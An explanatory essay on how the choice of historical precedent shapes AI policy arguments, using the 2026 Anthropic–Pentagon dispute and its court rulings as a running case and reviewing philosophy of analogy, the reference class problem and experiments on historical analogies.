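# Historical precedents in AI policy arguments: how the choice of comparison shapes the conclusion, and how to test it

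## One dispute over military AI and the precedents people reach for

A historical precedent, in a policy argument, is a past event that someone offers as a guide to a present decision. Arguments about artificial intelligence rely heavily on precedents, partly because the technology is too new to have much of a record of its own. People who disagree about what AI companies owe governments, and what governments may demand of them, cite precedents with conflicting lessons: the firms that supplied Nazi Germany, the defense research of the Cold War, the telephone companies that helped American agencies with surveillance, and arms control treaties.

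In 2026 one dispute attracted all of these comparisons. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, refused to let the US military use the model for two purposes. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Two courts have since ruled in the dispute, so the facts are unusually well documented, and a reader can compare the same facts with different precedents.

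### From the contract to the blacklist

The fullest account of the events is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides mostly do not dispute the facts in it. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

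Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, permitting uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and strikes it without a human decision. The exclusions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the exclusions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

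The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked for an "any lawful use" clause (also "all lawful uses"), which lets a government customer use an AI model for anything the law permits. Under such a clause, the supplier cannot object to a use that no law forbids. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the clause be included in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

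Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a hazard and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

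The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later narrowed Hegseth's restriction, saying in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* on Wiley Connect.

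A supply chain risk designation is a US government finding that bars a supplier's products from specified federal systems or contracts. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "we are very close here."

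OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break and soon amended it to add wording on domestic surveillance. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, and their outcomes are easy to confuse.

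| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security act |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | the same first two, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
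| Effect | designation set aside | designation in force |

The early orders split the same way. Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, and on April 8 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's case summary with the docket, records that the appeals judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement in wartime. The April order did not undo Lin's injunction, although the Congressional Research Service described it as doing so. Lin noted in her August order that the government had been complying with the injunction for more than five months.

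In August Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. Much of her reasoning concerned Michael's memorandum, which he wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, he attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government then argued instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned." Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

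Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had backed the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit majority took much the same view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 act. He reasoned that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

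Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the opinion, reports that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also found that Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training. This reasoning rested on a view about who should bear the risk of error. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's statement that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the dangers.

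Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the terms near it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. A contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract does not fit that definition. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

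The two courts reached very different conclusions about the same dispute, partly because the statutes were worded differently. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the First Amendment is the same in both courts, and on that question the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was because Anthropic had criticized the government in public, while Katsas concluded that it was because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

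They also weighed the same incidents differently. During an overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in it. Katsas thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The evidence about refusals also supports both sides. The incident Lin examined involved a health agency running the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. But Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two exclusions, which would concern a commander.

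The government faces the same difficulty in both cases. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas stressed that "the model is unpredictable," but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) observed that this is true of AI models in general. The government conceded as much in San Francisco. If opacity alone justified exclusion, it would justify excluding every supplier, so the remaining question is whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic.

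On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main complaint, that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse.

### Four precedents, four verdicts

The courts were deciding what the Pentagon may do under particular laws. Much of the public argument was instead about whether Anthropic was right to refuse and whether the Pentagon was right to insist, and in that debate people turned to history.

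Critics of the Pentagon's demand recalled IBM's business with Nazi Germany and concluded that a supplier is responsible for what its customer does, even if the customer's law allows it. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter *Stratechery* compared AI with nuclear weapons and concluded that no state could leave control of something so powerful to a private company. Civil liberties advocates cited telephone companies' part in National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programs and concluded that the word "lawful" protects little when the government interprets the law in secret. Supporters of an AI treaty invoked arms control and concluded that limits should come from agreements between states, with verification so that each party can check that the others comply.

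All of these people could accept every date in the chronology above, but they emphasize different facts. The IBM comparison centers on the customer's purpose, and the nuclear one on the power of the technology. A reader thinking of the NSA looks hard at the word "lawful" and may hardly notice that the Pentagon has rivals abroad, which is the starting point of the arms control comparison.

### The terms, applied to this dispute

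In an analogical argument, someone reasons that because two cases are alike in some respects, they are alike in another. The past event they draw a lesson from is the *source case*, and the present situation they apply it to is the *target case*. For the critics who cite IBM, the source case is IBM's trade with Nazi Germany and the target case is the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic. It helps to state the target case narrowly, because "the Anthropic dispute" contains at least three: whether the company should have refused, whether the government could lawfully punish it for refusing, and whether the appeals court will rehear the case. A precedent that bears on one of these may not bear on the others.

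A *deciding condition* is a feature of the source case without which its outcome, or the moral verdict on it, would have been different. In the litigation, for example, Anthropic's petition cites Lin's August ruling as conflicting with the September decision, which makes her ruling a source case and the designation under the 2018 act the target. The Washington majority had already answered that her reading of the statute depended on the narrower definition in section 3252, where the threat comes from "an adversary." On that view, the narrower definition is a deciding condition that the target case lacks, so this part of the precedent does not carry over. Henderson replies, in effect, that the target case does meet the condition, because the broader definition also requires hostile intent. Lawyers routinely check whether deciding conditions are present in the target case, but people who cite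 IBM or the atomic bomb in a policy argument often don't.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to predict or judge a present one. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that ended in a given way. Forecasting from the record of similar cases, and not from the details of the present one, is called taking the *outside view*. Morse (2026) takes the outside view in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He notes that in three major cases since 2018, the same appeals court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch, and he infers that the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's challenge.

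The forecast may well prove right, but three reversals do not establish a base rate without a count of the comparable rulings that the full court left alone. If there were 27 of those, to take a hypothetical number, the base rate would be 3 in 30, or 10 percent, and a rehearing would seem unlikely. Choosing past cases because of how they ended is called *selection on the outcome*, and it makes that ending look more common than it was. The base rate also depends on which class of cases is counted. Anthropic's petition belongs to the class of all requests for a rehearing by a full federal appeals court, and those courts seldom grant them. Someone who starts from that class instead of Morse's cases will expect a refusal rather than a rehearing.

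So in this small example the reference class determines the forecast, and the particulars of Anthropic's case hardly affect it. Comparisons with IBM, nuclear weapons, the telephone companies and arms control don't produce a percentage, but we can still ask, as with any argument from precedent, how much of the conclusion comes from the facts and how much from the choice of precedent. A first test is to keep the facts, substitute a different precedent and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, whoever made the argument still needs to give a reason for choosing that precedent over others.

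## The parts of an argument from precedent

Written out in full, an argument from precedent has five parts: the source case, its similarities to the target case, the link between those similarities and the outcome in the source case, the known differences between the two cases, and the conclusion about the target. A slogan such as "Remember IBM" names a source case and hints at a conclusion, but listeners have to fill in the rest, which makes it hard to give a reason for preferring one precedent to another. People usually state the source case and the conclusion, and perhaps a few similarities. They seldom state the link, although it is often what they disagree about.

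### An invented example

Suppose a mapping company once sold satellite images to an army under a contract that banned using them to choose targets. The army used them to choose targets anyway, and the company learned of it three years later from a newspaper. An AI company is now about to sell the same army a model, with the same ban in the contract, and a critic predicts that the army will break this ban too.

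The source case is the mapping company's sale. The critic points to two likenesses: both contracts contain the ban, and neither seller can see what the army does with the product. The link is the critic's explanation of what went wrong. The mapping company could not see how officers used the images, so the officers risked nothing by breaking the ban, and they broke it when it got in their way. A known difference is that a satellite image is equally useful for any purpose, while the AI company has trained its model to refuse requests to choose targets. The conclusion is that the army will break the AI company's ban too.

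Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, devised a layout for such arguments in the 1960s. Her simplest example, which Paul Bartha reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), is about whether there might be humans on the moon. One column shows that the earth is a sphere, has an atmosphere, and has humans living on it. The other shows that the moon is a sphere and has no atmosphere, with a question mark in the row for humans. Hesse called the relations across a row, which are likenesses and differences between the two cases, *horizontal*. The relations down a column are *vertical*. They hold inside a single case and are usually causal, as when the earth's atmosphere helps explain why people can live here.

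The critic's argument looks like this in Hesse's layout:

| | Mapping company (source) | AI company (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Contract bans choosing targets | Same |
| Likeness | Seller cannot see the army's use | Same |
| Likeness | Head office in the capital | Same |
| Difference | Images serve any purpose | Model refuses some requests |
| Not yet known | Officers were short of time | ? |
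| Outcome | Army broke the ban | ? |

The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to list likenesses and differences. Such a list fills in the rows, but deciding which rows matter requires the vertical relations. For example, both companies have their head office in the capital, but nothing connects that fact to the broken ban, so it adds nothing to the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) rejects any rule that scores an analogy by counting likenesses against differences, because some of each will be irrelevant.

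Even a relevant likeness can mislead, because it may not extend to the property being inferred. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton recalls that scientists concluded that heat is a substance whose quantity never changes, because it flows from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid would. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work and back, so its quantity can change.

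Hesse set three conditions for a good argument of this kind. The two cases must share observable features, the relations within the source must be causal, and the cases must not be known to differ in the features essential to those relations. These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted "electrical fluid" in the laboratory. His argument was good even though he had only a list of twelve properties that lightning and the fluid shared, with no causal account connecting those properties to the attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, the fact that one company sells pictures and the other sells software matters a great deal to what the product can refuse to do, but hardly affects whether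 the army pays its bills on time.

### Bartha's two requirements

Bartha's account keeps Hesse's layout but starts from the vertical relations. He restates its two requirements in a reply to Norton, *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). *Prior association* requires the arguer to state clearly how the likenesses connect to the outcome in the source. This connection may be causal, statistical, explanatory or functional. *Potential for generalization* requires that there be no known obstacle to the same connection holding in the target.

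Because the critic has stated a link, we can check it. Suppose the army's inquiry found that one commander had never read the contract and that everyone else had obeyed it. The seller's inability to monitor the army would then explain very little, and the similarity the critic relies on would be irrelevant. To defend the link, the critic needs evidence about the source case, for example that the same officers had obeyed bans that other sellers could monitor. People who cite a precedent in passing tend to skip this ordinary historical work.

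The model's refusals are the obstacle to look for in the target case. On the critic's account, officers broke the ban because doing so was easy and carried no risk. If the model reliably refuses to choose targets, breaking the ban is no longer easy, and the argument fails however similar the two contracts are. But if officers can get around the refusals by rewording a request, or if the company has supplied a version that doesn't refuse, the difference doesn't weaken the argument. So the dispute over the precedent depends on how well the model's refusals work, which engineers can test.

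Bartha calls the deciding conditions of the source case, the features that a link depends on, *critical*. Other, secondary features can make an analogy somewhat stronger or weaker but cannot make it fail. Easwaran summarizes the rule in a review of Bartha's 2010 book, *By Parallel Reasoning*: a conclusion is plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and we know of no critical feature on which they differ.

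This is a low standard, which worried Easwaran for much of the book until Bartha's comparison with shopping for a used car reassured him. A buyer who is still considering one car should not rule out a second that shares some of the features she cares about and, as far as she knows, differs in none of them. She has a reason to look at the second car, but not yet to buy it. Bartha's theory uses "plausible" in the same modest sense, so a critic who meets both requirements has shown that a breach is worth investigating, but not that one is likely.

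Even a weak analogy can be worth investigating. Easwaran describes the old argument that Mars might support life because, like the earth, it orbits the sun, has a moon and turns on its axis. The argument gave researchers things to look for, such as water and an atmosphere. The discovery that Mars lacks them counted heavily against the argument, but evidence that Mars had both several billion years ago partly revived it.

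Norton doubts that any general scheme can do this sorting. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that they were mountaintops, because mountains on earth catch the sun in the same way. Norton argues that the earth was only a convenient illustration, and that the inference rested on the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the moon. In his view, anyone who doubts such an inference should investigate the underlying fact instead of refining a theory of analogy. Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but answers that in many arguments people are trying to establish the fact that the two cases share, so they cannot start from it.

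Most policy arguments are in the position that Bartha describes. If we knew that armies break any ban that a seller cannot monitor, the critic could leave out the mapping company. We don't know that, and one case is not enough to establish it. The natural next step is to collect more cases and count how they ended, but someone first has to decide what kind of case to collect.

### A case belongs to many classes

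The English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man named John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. We want to know whether he will survive another year. In Venn's illustration, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three reference classes, and each has a different base rate.

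Venn thought the problem mild when the classes fit inside one another, as Englishmen fit inside humanity. We can then move to narrower classes, each more like the case in hand, and stop when too few people are left for a stable figure. The problem is much worse when the classes only overlap. Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. These figures don't settle whether an Englishman with consumption should go, because they are compatible with nearly all such people dying there or nearly all recovering.

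Venn wrote that in practice we would go by the state of the man's lungs, not his birthplace. But that relies on medical knowledge that is not in the figures. In Bartha's terms, we choose the class by the feature that has a stated link to the outcome.

In the twentieth century, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the standard rule for choosing a class, which is to use the narrowest one with good statistics. Most later theories keep some version of this rule, and it works well enough for an insurer with millions of records. But it often fails to identify a single class, because the number of cases falls quickly as classes narrow and the rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough. When classes overlap, Reichenbach saw no formal solution and advised collecting data on the people who belong to both. Henry Kyburg, John Pollock and other philosophers have since argued that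 we can often draw an informative conclusion without those data, although they disagree about how.

A frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general models, is in the consumptive Englishman's position. It belongs to at least four classes at once:

- It is a defense contractor, as Anthropic became when it signed its Pentagon agreement in 2025. The relevant record is how military buyers and their suppliers have settled disputes over contract terms.
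- It resembles a communications firm, because people confide private matters to its products and governments may want to see them. Here the record consists of companies that received official demands for their customers' data.
- Its models can help select and strike targets, which puts it among weapons developers. People who choose this class look at how much say the makers of earlier weapons kept over their use.
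- It is also a general-purpose supplier that sells much the same product to hospitals, schools and armies. Makers of computers, trucks and steel belong here.

None of these classes contains another. Only the few AI developers with military contracts belong to all four, and their shared record is little more than a year long. The narrowest class therefore has almost no statistics, so under Reichenbach's rule we have to use a broader class, but the rule doesn't determine which of the four. We also have to define the outcome before we can count cases, because "the government got its way" and "the public later thought the company had done right" would give different base rates even within a single class.

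Venn also noticed that people who can choose their class will choose the one that treats them best, which disturbs the statistics. An insurer could set its rates from either of the Madeira tables and break even overall, but only until consumptive Englishmen found out that they would pay less by applying as consumptives. An AI company has a similar choice. It has reason to present itself as a defense contractor when it bids for military work, and as a general-purpose supplier when someone asks it to answer for what a customer did.

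### Whether the problem can be avoided

In "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, not only the one that treats probability as a frequency, the share of cases in a class.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which an event occurs, so it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it varies with the evidence one includes. A propensity theorist treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, but has to say which features belong to the set-up. Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, but they face a similar choice once we ask which frequencies or experts a sensible person's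 beliefs should follow.

Some versions of these theories avoid the problem. A very permissive subjectivist, for example, lets people believe anything to any degree as long as their beliefs are consistent with each other. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave unclear why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities.

Hájek distinguishes the question of what an event's probability really is from the question of which probability we should use. He argues that the first question goes away if we accept that all probability is conditional. Smith has a probability of surviving given that he is thirty, or given that he has cancer, but no unconditional probability of surviving. Hájek concedes that he has not answered the second question. His partial answer is still useful for policy arguments, because it means that a forecast about an AI company is incomplete until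 the forecaster adds a condition such as "considered as a defense contractor."

Jonathan Fuller tried to make the remaining question manageable in medicine by proposing that doctors treat a probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023) replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misidentifies the difficulty, because a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should inform the belief. This reply seems right and matches Hájek's view.

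Statistical tools for choosing a reference class are more useful when data are plentiful. An essay on legal evidence, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, recommends choosing by model selection, a family of methods that typically weigh how well a model fits the data against how complicated it is. A narrower class is then justified only if it predicts better. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* shows that such purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, such as an insurer, although they cannot solve it for any one individual. They are much less help to a government that is deciding what to do about one company and has only a few dozen loosely comparable episodes to draw on.

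The most useful reply for policy, and the least technical, comes from *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), another work on legal evidence. It concedes that the problem is everywhere but denies that it rules out formal analysis. An analyst can admit that choosing a class takes judgment and still do the analysis, or can give weights to several classes. Either way, the analyst should say why a class deserves attention, and the best reason is usually a link of the kind Bartha asks for. If the critic is right about why the army broke its promise, the class to count is sales in which the seller could not monitor the buyer, and it would matter less whether the sellers made maps, telephones or bombs.

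### Four jobs for a precedent

How similar two cases must be depends on the purpose of the argument. Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite but moderately skeptical listener, and he lets the standard of justification vary with the setting. In policy debates, people use precedents to predict what will happen, to assign blame, to provide a model for an institution, and to warn. The mapping company could be used for all four purposes.

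A prediction needs at least a rough probability, which a single case cannot supply. To forecast that the army will break the new ban, the critic needs a base rate drawn from armies that kept such promises as well as armies that broke them. Without one, the critic needs to understand the cause of the first breach well enough to show that it will operate again and that nothing in the new case is likely to counteract it.

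In an argument about blame, the vertical relation is a moral or legal principle that connects what someone did to the verdict on them, and it does not depend on base rates. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, a 1932 British case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a woman fell ill because of a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords held the manufacturer liable because it could foresee that carelessness would cause harm and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. How often bottles contained snails made no difference. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. Another court declined to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

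Someone who blames the AI company by comparing it with the mapping company therefore has to state the principle, perhaps that a seller should not rely on a promise it cannot check, and show that it applies to the AI company's conduct. The verdict on the mapping company also has to be sound. Lower courts must follow higher courts' decisions, but nobody in a policy debate is bound by earlier opinion, so a reader who thinks the mapping company did nothing wrong can reject the argument.

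Copying an institution is the most demanding of the four. Suppose the army later appointed an inspector to read the map room's logs, and the breaches stopped. Reformers who want an inspector for AI models have to show that the breaches stopped because of the inspector. They also have to show that the new setting has everything the inspector relied on: logs of what officers ask the model, someone with authority to read them, and commanders who tolerate the inspection. Any one of these could be a deciding condition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, similarly concludes from 43 works on nuclear precedents that transferring a policy directly requires a closer similarity than drawing a cautionary lesson does.

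A warning needs the least support, and Bartha's two requirements are about right for it. If the critic can explain how the first breach happened and nobody knows of anything that would prevent a second, the AI company should at least ask how it would find out about one. Whether it should refuse the sale also depends on how likely a breach is, how much harm it would do, and what would be lost by refusing. People often start by citing "it happened before" as a reason for care and end up treating it as a forecast.

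A warning is easy to support, so both sides of a dispute can usually find one. The mapping company's experience is a reason to distrust an army's promises. A defender of the army could cite a case where a supplier withheld something in an emergency and people died as a result, and that warning might be just as sound. To decide between them, we would need to know how often each kind of failure happens and how bad it is, or agree on who has the right to take the risk.

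## How far a precedent can sway judgment: experiments and archives

If both sides of a dispute can find a sound warning in the past, it matters how strongly a precedent sways the people who hear it. Psychologists have measured this by holding the facts of a case constant and changing which past event readers have in mind. Political scientists have looked for the same influence in the records of real decisions, where nobody controlled what officials knew or read.

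### Details that should not matter

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve an invented international crisis in which a small democracy faced an aggressive neighbor. Some students read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, in which the refugees fled in small boats. How refugees travel has no bearing on whether to defend their country, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful American response.

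Gilovich found a similar effect among people judging their own specialty. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. All three groups were small, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

Spellman and Holyoak (1992) offer an explanation in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*. Surface similarities strongly affect whether people think of a past event at all. Once they have it in mind, they are fairly good at comparing causes and setting superficial likenesses aside. An irrelevant detail therefore misleads people mainly by determining which event they compare with the present one. In the invented case of the mapping company, a critic might have thought of the company only because its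 head office was also in the capital. The critic's argument could still be sound, but the critic might never have thought of a better precedent.

### Who plays Churchill

Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the following January an American-led coalition went to war to drive it out. Supporters of the war compared Saddam with Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam. On the first two days after the fighting began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to say who or what in the Second World War matched Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George H. W. Bush.

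Many students knew too little history to answer, which left 42 usable sets of matches. Of those 42 students, 34 matched Bush and the United States to a leader and his own country, either Franklin Roosevelt and the United States or Winston Churchill and Britain. This choice affected the other matches too. Among students who found a match for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had matched the United States to itself chose Britain, while none of those who had matched the United States to Britain did.

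In a second experiment, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but emphasizing different events. One described how Churchill inspired the British and how the United States stayed out until Japan bombed it. Another described Roosevelt's wish to enter the war and the arms he sent to the Allies. Among students who gave one of the two consistent pairings, 11 of the 13 who had read the first history cast Bush as Churchill, and 11 of the 12 who had read the second cast him as Roosevelt.

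So a writer can change what a precedent suggests without changing the precedent or writing anything false. Checking the historical facts will not reveal this, so a reader also has to ask which facts the writer left out. But the students only matched roles and were not asked whether the war was wise, so the experiment does not support Spellman and Holyoak's remark that it would hardly exaggerate to say "the United States went to war over an analogy."

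People tend to assign the roles in a historical comparison as a set, which matters for comparisons with IBM. Anyone who accepts that Anthropic plays IBM's role has partly accepted that the Pentagon plays Nazi Germany's, before hearing any argument about the Pentagon.

### Lessons from Versailles and Munich

A precedent might also change what people expect to happen. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested this with two opposite lessons about the origins of the Second World War. Some readers learned that the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 had helped cause the war. Others learned that Britain and France had helped cause it by appeasing Hitler in the Munich Agreement of 1938, which let him take part of Czechoslovakia.

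All of them then read an invented newspaper article about the nuclear deal between Iran and a group of countries led by the United States. The article described the American stance as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Readers divided 100 percent among three things Iran might do within five years: use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, use it for weapons, or give up its nuclear program. The researchers subtracted the weapons figure from the civilian one to get a score from −100 to 100. If the lessons worked, readers of the Versailles text would expect worse results from an uncompromising stance, and readers of the Munich text from a conciliatory one.

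In the first study, with 132 mostly Belgian students, the averages fit this prediction. An uncompromising stance lowered the score by about 20 points among those who had read about Versailles and raised it by about 4 among those who had read about Munich. But individual answers varied so much that chance could easily have produced the gap. When the researchers repeated the study with 392 British adults, an uncompromising stance lowered the score by 6 or 7 points whichever lesson people had read.

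In the third study, participants read that American airstrikes on Al Qaeda in 1998 had either provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001 or prevented something worse, then forecast how well Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State would go. In the fourth, participants read that Kosovo's 1991 independence referendum had been either a major or a minor cause of the later war there, then forecast what would happen in Catalonia after its 2017 referendum.

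The figures below are correlations. Zero means the lesson had no effect, and a negative number means forecasts moved in the direction of the lesson. An asterisk marks a result that chance is unlikely to explain. "Less informed" readers are those one standard deviation below average in how much they said they knew and cared about current events.

| Study | Lesson from | Forecast about | All readers | Less informed readers |
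|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (132 people) | Versailles or Munich | Iran | −0.13 | −0.32* |
| 2 (392) | Versailles or Munich | Iran | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 (361) | 1998 airstrikes | Islamic State | −0.14* | −0.22* |
| 4 (397) | Kosovo | Catalonia | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pooled | | | −0.04 | −0.12* |

The pooled effect for all readers is tiny, about 3 points on the 200-point scale, and might be zero. For less informed readers it is about 10 points. Only the third study found a clear effect across all readers, and even that result is uncertain, because the raw averages in the paper's table show the opposite of the effect described in its text. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that the fourth study may have failed because both versions put some blame on the referendum, so both could have made readers pessimistic.

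The finding about less informed readers is more interesting, but it isn't secure either. The researchers noticed it while exploring data from the first study, then predicted it for the second and found it again. But in the second study it came at least as much from well-informed readers, whose forecasts tended to go against the lesson, as from less informed readers who followed it. When the researchers pooled the studies using a method that allows the true effect to vary between them, the result for less informed readers was no longer clearly different from zero.

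In the third study, Ghilani and colleagues asked readers how similar they thought the two interventions were. They found no sign that the lesson had less effect on readers who saw little similarity, so rejecting a bad comparison may not be enough to avoid its influence.

### When a president cites history

In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans to test whether politicians win approval for a policy by citing a precedent. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2030 and a president's response to it. In some versions the president justified the response with a precedent, and in the control version he gave no reason. In one scenario, China invaded Taiwan, and the president proposed a strong military response and cited Munich. In another, China began building a military base in Panama, and he ordered a naval blockade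 and cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

Citing a precedent raised the share of respondents who thought the president had chosen the best strategy, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The effect was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among hawks and doves. But it seemed to depend on whether the precedent directly supported the policy. In a scenario about Iran, the president ordered a limited strike on nuclear sites and cited the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the government. Neither precedent clearly raised approval of the strike.

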